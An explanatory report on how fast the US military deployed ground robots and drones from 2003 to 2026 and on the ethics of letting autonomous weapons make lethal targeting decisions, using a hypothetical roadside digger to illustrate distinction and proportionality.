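# Military robots in US service: how fast they were deployed, and the ethics of automating moral decisions in combat

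## What are military robots, and which decisions can be handed to them?

A military robot, or unmanned system, is a vehicle or aircraft that armed forces use with no person aboard. It is steered by a remote operator or by its own software. Military robots include hand-thrown camera planes, tracked machines with a gripper arm, boats, and large aircraft that carry missiles. US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones and no ground robots. They had thousands of each by the end of 2008, and in 2026 they are planning for hundreds of thousands.

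The growth in those numbers does not show that robots were making more decisions about killing. Most US robots of the 2000s carried no weapon, and people steered them remotely. A typical aircraft was a small camera drone such as the hand-launched Raven, and a typical ground robot let a bomb-disposal team in Iraq inspect a suspicious object from a safe distance. An army can deploy many more machines like these without letting any of them decide whether to kill, and it can hand over that decision through a software update to robots it already owns.

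An invented case illustrates the second one. A camera shows a person digging at night beside a road that soldiers will drive down in the morning. The person may be burying a bomb, or may be a farmer irrigating a field, which people in hot regions often do after dark. On an infrared screen, both look like a warm shape bending over near a road.

### The steps of an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide an attack on a target that turns up during an operation into six steps: find, fix (identify), track, target (decide), engage (strike) and assess. Tracking continues through the middle steps. The Pentagon has since revised this doctrine, but the 2018 edition is the latest publicly available.

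Finding the digger means a sensor picks up something that could matter. In the "fix" step, analysts focus more sensors on the spot, establish exactly where it is, and try to identify what they are looking at from its observable characteristics. They then keep watching. If they lose sight of the digger, they may have to identify the person again or even start over.

The decision to attack is made in the step called "target". Staff check the proposed target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to bystanders and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the attack. Striking means carrying out that order, and assessing means checking afterwards what the weapon hit and what it did.

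These steps can be much shorter when one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile. The Joint Chiefs note that finding and fixing may then happen almost at once, and that approval may need much less coordination. In the digger's case, a quick exchange between two people at one screen could replace a discussion at headquarters.

### Four ways to divide the work

People make all the judgments when a weapon is remotely operated. A crew on the ground flies the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, for example, over a satellite link, studies its video and fires its missiles. Operating such weapons takes more people than the word "unmanned" suggests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts three to six people behind a single small strike drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who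 decides whether to strike.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), formally defines the next two kinds. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Switchblade 600, a small American flying bomb, fits this description. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an operator did most of the piloting in earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, when the onboard guidance could keep following the chosen target even after the radio link failed. The definition allows much more automation than this, since software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as an operator still does the selecting.

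An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition doesn't require modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source, has arguably qualified since the early 1990s. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, also count landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive. According to the ICRC, the autonomous weapons that armies use today typically attack missiles, radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a supervisor who can step in.

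It is unclear whether anyone has gone well beyond that. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, as autonomous, and the drone can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. The CSIS analysts write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

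Finally, a decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting and became a Pentagon programme of record in March 2026. A separate weapon, quite possibly a remotely operated one, does the firing.

| Step | Remotely operated (Reaper) | Semi-autonomous (Switchblade 600) | Autonomous (Harpy) | Decision support (Maven) |
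|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, through the machine's camera | Person; software may help | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person; software may help | Machine, by matching signals to a stored profile | Machine proposes, person checks |
| Decide | Person | Person selects the target | Machine selects the target; a person chose when and where to launch | Person, with a recommendation on the screen |
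| Strike | Person | Machine homes in | Machine | A separate weapon |
| Assess | Person | Person | Person | Person; software may help |

Most of the argument about military robots concerns the "decide" row, where the line is less clear than the definitions suggest. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether an operator has selected those targets if the drones then hunt them one by one. The digger's case is easier. An operator who marks the digger on the screen has selected an individual, but a weapon programmed to attack anyone who digs beside this road tonight has only a description of a class,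 which makes it autonomous by the Pentagon's wording.

The same drone can be an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on whether an operator makes the final decision on each target. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under human supervision, which makes it an autonomous weapon. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which makes it a semi-autonomous one.

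There is also a dispute about whether decision-support software counts as an autonomous weapon. The CSIS analysts argue that targeting software should count once it can select and engage targets without an operator, because the lethal choice then happens in the software and the drone only carries it out. The ICRC leaves decision-support systems out of its legal analysis of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said in a statement to Bloomberg, which appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

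### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss these weapons usually talk about a "loop" instead. A person in the loop must start each attack. A person on the loop watches as the machine starts attacks and can stop them. A person out of the loop neither starts attacks nor supervises them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pairs "in" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on" with supervised autonomous ones and "out" with full autonomy. The Pentagon classes a weapon with a person on the loop as autonomous, even though someone is watching it, because the machine still selects the targets.

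If an operator in the loop hesitates over the digger, the weapon doesn't fire, but with a supervisor on the loop, it fires unless the supervisor stops it. The ICRC (2019) says that effective supervision requires an understanding of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so. A supervisor with two seconds to decide, or twelve screens to watch, may have little control over the weapon.

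The phrase "human in the loop" is also less established in official policy than its popularity suggests. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision of the directive, found the phrase nowhere in Pentagon policy. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase has since caught on inside the Pentagon. An official there told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg's reporters read, uses the phrase for current practice but anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put humans on the loop rather than in it.

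### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of war apply to the digger. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A digger who is planting a bomb is therefore a lawful target during that act, but one who is farming is not.

Much of this depends on things that no camera records, such as a person's intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects him if he wants to sell them, but he is temporarily a lawful target if he means to help the enemy, even though footage of the two thefts might be identical. A person's status can also change within seconds. A fighter who lays down his rifle and raises both hands may not be attacked, but to a sensor his movements could look like those of a fighter about to shoulder his rifle, who is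 still a lawful target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be presumed a civilian if there is doubt.

Even when the target is lawful, the customary rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck 2012, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*). Suppose the digger really is burying a bomb and a family is asleep in a house thirty metres away. Software can estimate the blast and the likely number of people indoors. US targeting staff already produce such estimates, and the Joint Chiefs treat them as informing the commander's view of proportionality. But an estimate can't determine whether the harm would be excessive, because "excessive" has no unit. *The principle of proportionality*, by legal experts at the aid organisation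 Diakonia, calls the rule one of the hardest to apply because it requires balancing two things that have little to do with each other. The military advantage also depends on the circumstances. Killing the bomb-planter achieves more if a convoy is due at dawn than if engineers will sweep the road first anyway.

The ICRC thinks the people who plan and order attacks must make these judgments themselves, because the judgments depend on context and values and are hard to reduce to a formula. Some lawyers argue that the law requires only that a certain analysis be done, and would allow a machine to do it if one could someday do it as well as an officer. That reading seems tenable for the rules as written, but someone would still have to decide in advance how much civilian harm is too much, which no instrument can measure.

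### Three ways to decide about the digger

The questions of fact at the roadside are roughly these:

- Is the shape an adult, or a child?
- What is going into the ground, if anything is?
- Is there a field here with a ditch, and does its owner water it at night?
- Has anyone planted bombs on this stretch before?
- Who else is near enough to get hurt?
- When will the next vehicle come past, and could a patrol get there first?

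More cameras, better software or a longer wait could help with every one of them. The moral questions do not yield in the same way:

- How sure must anyone be before killing a person over this? Is four chances in five enough?
- How much extra risk should soldiers accept in order to spare someone who may be a farmer?
- If a warning shot or an arrest would also stop the bomb, is killing still justified?
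- Does it matter if someone forced or paid the digger to do it?
- Who answers for it if the digger was watering a field?

When a person decides, the same person has to answer both sets of questions. An officer can watch for another ten minutes, ask a local unit about the field, or send a patrol. The officer can also be exhausted, frightened or angry about last week's bomb, and make the wrong decision.

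When a person approves a machine's advice, the questions on the list have already been partly answered. Suppose the screen shows a box around a figure, labelled "probable bomb-planting, 85 per cent". That number may well be better than the officer's own guess, but it is only a summary of how closely this scene resembles earlier ones. Whether 85 per cent is enough to kill on is a separate question. Whoever set the software to raise an alert at 80 has already given a kind of answer to it, and the officer may never learn who that was or why they chose that threshold. The officer can still reopen every question, if there is time and a reason to.

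The ICRC objects to the shorthand "the machine decides" because a person always decides to launch the weapon. That decision comes earlier and covers more than a decision to fire at a particular target. A commander who activates a weapon at dusk, with a profile of people digging near the road, has passed judgment on everyone who will match that profile before dawn, without knowing who they are or whether anyone will come. The weapon can then check only the facts its sensors can register, so the commander has to settle the moral questions before activating it. The ICRC's lawyers conclude that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, and they find it difficult to picture a realistic battle in which using it against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Their *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), addressed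 to the states that negotiate on such weapons at the United Nations, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence. The US government, by contrast, argued in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians.

### Moral engagement

The three arrangements also differ in how much moral engagement they require of the person involved. Moral engagement means seeing an act of killing as one's own, weighing the reasons for and against it, and feeling answerable for it. An officer who thinks "I am about to kill this person, who may be a farmer, and I will have to live with it" is morally engaged. One who thinks "the system flagged it and I cleared the flag" is much less so, if at all. The idea is similar to the concerns about human agency and moral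 responsibility in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, which finds them most acute for weapons that target people directly.

Moral engagement is a state of mind, so it is distinct from being in the loop and from legal liability. An operator in the loop can approve forty strikes in a shift without morally engaging with any of them, while a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may have agonized over its target profile. Either can be legally liable, whatever they felt. Moral engagement also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a conscientious officer can weigh everything carefully and still kill a civilian.

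## How did the US military go from a handful of robots to thousands after 2003?

The best-known figures for this growth come from P. W. Singer, then a scholar at the Brookings Institution. He interviewed robot makers, drone pilots and generals for his book *Wired for War* (2009). His *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009) lists no US robots on the ground in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 at the end of 2005 and about 12,000 at the end of 2008. He put the US drone inventory at 5,331 in 2008, and his *War of the Robots* (2010) gives over 7,000.

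On these figures, the number of ground robots grew from 150 to 2,400 during 2005, doubling about every three months. Over the next three years it grew to 12,000, doubling about every fifteen months.

### Checking the count

The figure of 12,000 is less certain than the others. Singer wrote in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that all 12,000 robots were on the ground in Iraq. About three weeks earlier, in *Wired for War?* (2009), a short piece for Brookings, he had given 12,000 as the total inventory, which would also include robots in Afghanistan, in repair shops and at bases in the United States. De Luce (2009) gave a figure of "at least 10,000" that August in *US military embraces robot 'revolution'*, a report for the news agency AFP.

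The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which bought, issued and repaired ground robots for the Army and the Marine Corps, gave yearly totals for these robots in its *NDIA Briefing* (2007), slides for an arms-industry association.

| Year | Singer | Robotic Systems Joint Project Office |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0 in the invasion of Iraq | 22, in Afghanistan |
| 2004 | 150 in Iraq | 162 |
| 2005 | 2,400 in Iraq | 1,800 |
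| 2006 | no figure | 4,000 |
| 2007 | no figure | 5,000 |
| 2008 | about 12,000 | no figure |

The two counts roughly agree up to 2005. The office's total then more than doubled in 2006 but rose by only a quarter in 2007. According to AFCEA's *U.S. Robots Surge Onto the Battlefield*, apparently from early 2008, the office's deputy manager, Duane Gotvald, expected "over 6,000 systems" by the end of that year. For Singer's 12,000 to have been in Iraq that December, the military would have had to send about 7,000 more robots in little over a year, after adding only 1,000 the year before.

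Later Pentagon figures make that very unlikely. Citing the Pentagon's 2009 plan for unmanned systems, Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010) reports that at least 6,000 ground robots were deployed in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) estimates that about 8,000 had ever seen action in the two wars.

Singer counted close to 2,000 Talons in the field in 2008. These tracked robots were made by the Massachusetts firm Foster-Miller. Its rival iRobot reported 2,500 PackBots in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009. Singer also wrote that the two firms had made most of the robots used by bomb-disposal teams. If their 4,500 machines were more than half of all the ground robots in the two wars, the total was below 9,000.

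Robots on order may explain the higher figures. Singer mentions contracts from 2008 for up to 5,000 more PackBots and Talons, and StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) put the number at 7,000. StrategyPage, a military news site and a weaker source than the Pentagon, expected that most would never arrive, because roadside bombings in Iraq had fallen sharply and the contracts allowed the Army to cancel. Adding the 5,000 to 7,000 robots on order to the 5,000 in service gives 10,000 to 12,000, the same range as in the press. This explanation is a guess, and the project office may also have left out robots run by the Navy and the Air Force. A cautious estimate for the end of 2008 is 6,000 to 8,000 ground robots in the two wars, which would mean the number had doubled roughly every year and a half since 2005.

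Singer's drone figures are better supported. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) lists 163 unmanned aircraft in February 2003 and nearly 7,500 by 2010. "A handful" therefore describes only the drones that flew in the invasion, when the Army's V Corps had one. The inventory doubled about every fourteen months as it grew from 163 to 5,331.

Most of those aircraft were very small. More than seven in ten of the drones in the Research Service's table are Ravens, which weigh four pounds and are launched by hand. The three types it lists for precision strike, the Predator, the Reaper and the Gray Eagle, add up to 241, or about 3 per cent of the total. Crewed aircraft still received 92 per cent of the Pentagon's money for buying aircraft, according to the legal news site Lawfare.

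### Why the numbers grew so fast

Roadside bombs were the main reason the military sent more robots to the ground war. At the peak in 2006, insurgents in Iraq carried out nearly 2,000 bomb attacks a month, and Singer attributes 40 per cent of US troop deaths there to these bombs. A bomb-disposal team could answer more than 600 calls in one tour. When soldiers began asking for robots, officials told suppliers to send every machine they could spare, and nearly 160 had been shipped by April 2004, according to *Makers of ground robots ask for better sensors and communication links* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. No single company could produce that many, so the military used machines from five.

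The expansion was easier because suitable robots already existed. iRobot, better known for its Roomba vacuum cleaner, had developed the PackBot under a 1998 contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and US troops had used it to search caves in Afghanistan. The PackBot weighs 42 pounds, is about the size of a lawnmower, and climbs stairs on rotating tracks called flippers. The bomb-disposal version has an arm with a zoom camera and a gripper, which the operator uses to take bombs apart. A PackBot cost just under $150,000. The MARCBOT, which looks like a toy truck with a camera on a mast, cost $5,000.

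The military also bought these robots outside its normal process, in which the services set out what they need, a joint review tests the request, and the project then competes for a place in the budget. In wartime, a commander can declare an urgent need, and special funds pay for something that meets it. The project office described its own version of this wartime process in *Ground Robots in War* (2006). Staff first assessed a robot in the United States and, if it did well, sent it to the war zone for 90 days. If it did well there too, they bought more with war funds. The formal acquisition process began only after that, when soldiers could already be relying on the robot in combat.

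The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2011 that systems bought this way had skipped rigorous review and that nobody had fully considered their long-term costs. The Congressional Research Service found that new drones had gone straight to the field without the usual competitions, which let the military test rival systems against each other first. Units ended up with about 20 types of ground robot. In 2006 the military was making 16,000 repairs a year to a fleet of about 4,000 robots.

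The number of drones grew mainly because of demand for surveillance. US forces were looking for fighters who lived among civilians, and finding them took long periods of watching. Officers told Singer that units requested about 300 hours of Predator video a day when the fleet could supply little more than 100. The number of Ravens, which let small units do some of the watching themselves, rose from 25 to 800 in the first two years of the Iraq war. The Air Force took twelve years to log its first 250,000 hours of drone flight but only one year, from December 2008, to log its third 250,000, according to Scientific American's *The Drone Wars*.

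Congress wanted more robots even before these wars. In 2000, at the urging of Senator John Warner, it set a goal that a third of the aircraft for attacks deep behind enemy lines should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Singer attributes this mainly to a belief that, after the quick victory in the 1991 Gulf War, the public would no longer accept casualties. The goals probably made robots easier to fund, but they explain little of the growth in numbers, since they did not cover robots like the Raven and the PackBot, which are neither deep-strike aircraft nor combat vehicles.

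### Lives saved

The project office counted 30,000 robot missions in Iraq in 2006, and teams found and cleared 11,100 bombs on those missions. Standard procedure was to send a robot first, and a person in a bomb suit only where the terrain stopped the robot.

In the 2011 *Roadmap*, a bomb-disposal operator describes the last days of a Talon robot named Gordon in Baghdad in 2007. A person in Gordon's place would very likely have died. One bomb went off about ten feet from it. Another flipped it over, and seven rounds then hit its underside in a firefight. After three days in the repair shop, it went out to search the gate of a house, where booby traps blew it up.

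Cliff Hudson, who coordinated the Pentagon's ground-robot programme, said of destroyed robots, "Every one lost is a soldier's life saved." But the military's records of those losses are hard to reconcile. In October 2006 the project office claimed that insurgents and accidents had destroyed more than a thousand robots, but a year later it put losses in Iraq for all of 2006 at 150. Both could be true only if more than 800 robots had been lost elsewhere or before 2006, when the military owned no more than about 1,800. The bomb totals also conflict. The Department of Defense credited robots with just over 11,000 bombs up to September 2010, about as many as the project office had claimed for 2006 alone.

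Even with good records, the formula would be too simple. Without a robot, some teams would have blown up the bomb from a distance or left it alone, so not every wrecked robot saved a soldier's life. The formula also leaves out robots that cleared a bomb and came back undamaged, though any one of them may have saved everyone in the next convoy. A real estimate would compare teams that had robots with similar teams that did not. Master Sergeant Bogosh, speaking about bomb-disposal teams to AFCEA in 2005, said that well over 100 people were alive because of robots, but admitted that an exact number was hard to calculate. A total in the hundreds by 2010 seems plausible.

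### SWORDS

Foster-Miller also built an armed version of the Talon, called SWORDS, with a gun mount in place of the gripper arm. Operators controlled it remotely by radio or fibre-optic cable, and those sent to Iraq carried a light machine gun. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported a claim by the company's Robert Quinn that a soldier who could normally hit a basketball at 300 metres could hit a nickel with SWORDS, because the mount held the gun steady.

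In December 2004, an article on a Pentagon website announced that soldiers might have armed robots early in 2005. Three reached Iraq in June 2007 but sat behind sandbags. According to Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Quinn said that senior Army leaders did not feel safe sending them on combat missions and had put them in fixed positions. He asked "why not just put it on a tripod" if the robot couldn't move.

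Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said the reason was that the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but he said "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed the urgent purchasing route, which had sped up development without thorough engineering, and feared that one bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for ten or twenty years.

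The SWORDS robots stayed in Iraq, as *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) explained, although *Popular Mechanics* had reported that the Army pulled them off the battlefield almost at once. Foster-Miller acknowledged three "uncommanded movements". The blog opswarfare (2008) judged the magazine's original paragraph misleading in light of the magazine's later clarification. Gotvald, whom Shay quotes, said that the 3rd Infantry Division had used SWORDS for surveillance and guard duty but had not used its gun in combat. Singer lists street patrols and sniping among its uses, which is hard to reconcile with the Army's account.

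A lack of money and training also held SWORDS back. The Army had approved 80 more, but in 2007 a spokesman blamed limited funding for the delay, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007). A year later, the responsible office had still not asked for the money. Quinn complained of a circular problem, in which the Army had no tactics for armed ground robots and could not develop any until it had enough of them to train with.

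The same purchasing shortcut had worked well for bomb-disposal robots, probably because their faults were unlikely to hurt anyone. If a PackBot moves the wrong way, it may wreck itself or set off a bomb that the team is already keeping clear of, whereas a robot's machine gun may swing round unexpectedly and point at the soldiers beside it.

Soldiers had apparently improvised an armed ground robot earlier in the war than SWORDS. Singer describes a unit that attached Claymore mines, which spray steel balls, to its MARCBOTs. When the soldiers suspected an ambush in an alley, they drove a robot in and set off the mine if they found insurgents, which also destroyed the $5,000 robot.

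### What people asked at the time

Singer's main worry was that discussion of the robots was not keeping up with their deployment. He asked who would answer for a robot that killed the wrong people, whether laws of war from the 1940s still fitted, and whether leaders would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. He also set out the case for robots, which is that an operator who is in no danger can wait, look again and hold fire, while a soldier bursting into a dark room has a fraction of a second to decide. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Wired for War*, Singer recalled a Pentagon robotics scientist who saw no ethical issue, only "just a product recall issue" if a machine kept killing the wrong person.

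Some serving officers were more concerned. Keith Shurtleff, an Army chaplain who taught ethics, worried that soldiers who saw their enemies as "blips on a screen" would lose the restraint that the horror of war provides. An Air Force lieutenant colonel who had led a Predator operation noticed how easily crews could forget that there were real people at the other end.

Lisa Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, made the most detailed objection in a 2010 paper for the Naval War College. She opposed sending armed ground robots to Iraq or Afghanistan, even with a person controlling every shot. Her first argument was that operators would mistake civilians for fighters more often than soldiers on the spot would. An operator sees through a camera with a narrower view and lower resolution than the human eye, and loses most other senses. Radio signals fade in concrete and steel, so in a city the operator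 also has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot and watch for danger there.

A soldier who had used SWORDS told Singer nearly the opposite, that its cameras let an operator read a name tag at 300 to 400 metres and see whether a man's rifle was on safe. Both accounts may be right, because an operator has time to zoom in when the robot is parked watching a checkpoint but not when it is driving through a family's house.

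Shay's second argument was that counterinsurgency depends on the population's trust, and that a force that sends a machine gun on tracks into a home shows the people inside that it values its own soldiers' safety above theirs. She rejected the comparison with the Predator, which can reach people in remote mountains where the United States has no troops. A ground robot's operator is already close to the target, so she saw no military need for the robot to do the shooting.

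Finally, she argued that soldiers must accept some risk in return for the right to kill, and that many were not ready for a weapon that put them further from the results of its use. She cited an Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only about 40 per cent agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported having mistreated civilians or damaged their property. Only 40 per cent of the Marines and 55 per cent of the soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian.

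These numbers are alarming, but they support her conclusion only if distance makes such behaviour worse. The people surveyed dealt with Iraqis face to face, often in fear or anger, so someone who favours robots could cite the same answers as a reason to put a screen between them.

Nobody seems to have studied these questions before the purchases. The military research that Singer (2009) describes in *In the Loop?* was mostly about how well armed robots would fight. In 2004, Army researchers found that armed ground robots, with their "quickdraw" response, were much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call for fire from elsewhere. A 2005 report from Joint Forces Command was subtitled "Taking the Human Out of the Loop". A Pentagon safety group came closest to an ethical question in 2006, when it discussed calming fears of killer robots by letting armed robots shoot at weapons but not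 at suspected fighters. Neither Singer nor Shay cites any earlier research on how operating an armed robot affects a soldier's judgment about killing.

Outside the military, there was little pressure to examine the use of robots in war. The ICRC, which now wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in effect told Singer that it was too busy with current disasters to spend time on what sounded like science fiction. In January 2010, Singer wrote that Congress had authorised billions of dollars for these programmes without holding any hearings on robots in war.

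The lack of research on killing mattered little for unarmed robots, which made up nearly all of the purchases, but it mattered more for the Predator, whose crews had been firing missiles since 2001. In 2011, the Department of Defense stressed that a person still chose every target for its armed unmanned systems. In the same document, it said it still needed policies on which decisions the military could "safely and ethically" delegate to machines.

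## How fast are the numbers growing now?

The Pentagon began a second expansion in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced a programme called Replicator. It aimed to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years, to keep pace with China. Three months later, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the programme's funding was uncertain and its details vague.

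It is unclear how many machines Replicator delivered. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon created in 2025, absorbed the programme. Officials have said little about the group's progress, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

### Drone Dominance

The record is better for Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme that started in 2025, because its managers post orders and deliveries on a public website. They mainly buy small one-way attack drones, which carry an explosive and are destroyed when it goes off. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 of them by 2027.

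The managers choose what to buy through contests called Gauntlets, held about every six months. Military operators fly the competing drones on mock missions, and the highest-scoring companies get orders. The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026 and had eleven winners.

Officials say they ordered 30,000 drones after that contest, but their own website listed 20,000 in June (Tech Times, *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target*, 2026) and 22,320 on 25 August (Roblin, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026). Tech Times attributes the gap to one winner that was still waiting for its contract. Roblin puts the initial contracts at no more than 3,000 drones each, so one missing contract can't explain a gap of 10,000.

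Deliveries were late as well. The schedule required companies to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months they had delivered 13,440, or 60 per cent, and some of those were still awaiting inspection. Roblin thinks a parts shortage is the likely cause. Russia and Ukraine build many millions of these drones a year from cheap Chinese components, which US law forbids the military to use, and American and European factories probably don't make enough substitutes yet.

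The drones seem to be improving quickly. Only 24 per cent of those in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres. In the second, at Fort Carson in Colorado, all 11 models that operators tested at long range reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. It eventually wants 150,000 per contest, at a target price of about $3,000 each instead of $5,000, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*.

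If orders rose from 30,000 after the first Gauntlet to 150,000 after the fourth and last, they would double about every eight months. The fourth Gauntlet is unlikely before the autumn of 2027, so the Pentagon could miss its 2027 goal even if every Gauntlet goes well.

The Army announced a larger number in December 2025, saying that $1 billion would buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. This is probably an earlier target for the same programme, not an additional purchase. The period and budget are nearly the same, and the Army's figures work out to just under $3,000 per drone, which is Drone Dominance's target price.

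Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further at an Army conference in October 2026, predicting "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and into the millions" in later years, Military Times reported. Known orders are well short of that. Even with all 60,000 drones from the second Gauntlet, Drone Dominance would have ordered only 80,000 to 90,000. Hegseth may have been counting other purchases or referring to fiscal year 2027, which had begun two weeks earlier.

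### Attack drones in the war with Iran

US forces first used one-way attack drones in combat on 28 February 2026, in strikes on Iran. Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) describes LUCAS as reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed drone. It costs about $35,000 and is much larger than the drones in the Gauntlets. Its maker based it on a practice target that can carry 40 pounds and has a range of about 500 miles. US forces first used one-way attack boats on 12 July, according to Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026).

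In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered over 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The announcement is reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The total overstates the number of robots, because more than 24,000 of the systems are for defence against drones, a category that includes equipment such as jammers as well as interceptor drones. The rest are just over 1,300 one-way attack aircraft and just over 100 sea drones. The package cost about $782 million.

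### The money

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and related work, compared with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before. Less than a third of the new request, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned systems. The rest would go to defences against drones ($14.4 billion), "contested logistics", or supplying forces under attack ($13.5 billion), "collaborative autonomy", broadly the software that lets machines work together ($4.5 billion), and institutional systems and personnel ($4.3 billion).

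Hegseth said in October that he was also seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. This is almost certainly the same money as the $53.6 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported in April that the Autonomous Warfare Group's request consisted of $1 billion in the regular budget and $53.6 billion in reconciliation. Military Times counts the two amounts separately, which would put the total above $100 billion. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", but $46 billion of that is for AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

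By 5 December 2026, Congress had approved none of the $53.6 billion. The money was part of a $350 billion reconciliation package for defence, of which House Republicans had offered only $60 billion in July. Mesa (2026) explains in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the Senate had not voted on even that smaller amount before the November elections, in which Democrats won control of the next Congress. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full package "is not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged on 5 December that the package would probably not pass and said the administration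 was considering "different vehicles".

In the regular budget, a Senate committee's bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group. This is about 12 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted, and the bill is not yet law. Still, the $3 billion would be about thirteen times the $225.9 million the group received for 2026.

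| | Announced | Funded | Ordered | Delivered | Used in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Several thousand within two years (2023) | | | | |
| Drone Dominance | 340,000 over two years (Army, December 2025); more than 200,000 by 2027 (current goal) | Enough for the orders so far | 22,320 by 25 August 2026; about 60,000 more planned | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 | |
| One-way attack aircraft for Central Command | | Part of $782 million | | More than 1,300 by November 2026 | Yes, from 28 February 2026; number unknown |
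| Sea drones for Central Command | | Part of $782 million | | More than 100 by November 2026 | Yes, from 12 July 2026; number unknown |
| Hegseth's forecast | Hundreds of thousands "this year", millions later (October 2026) | | | | |
| 2027 request for drones and autonomy | $53.6 billion | None by 5 December 2026 | | | |

### A command for autonomous warfare

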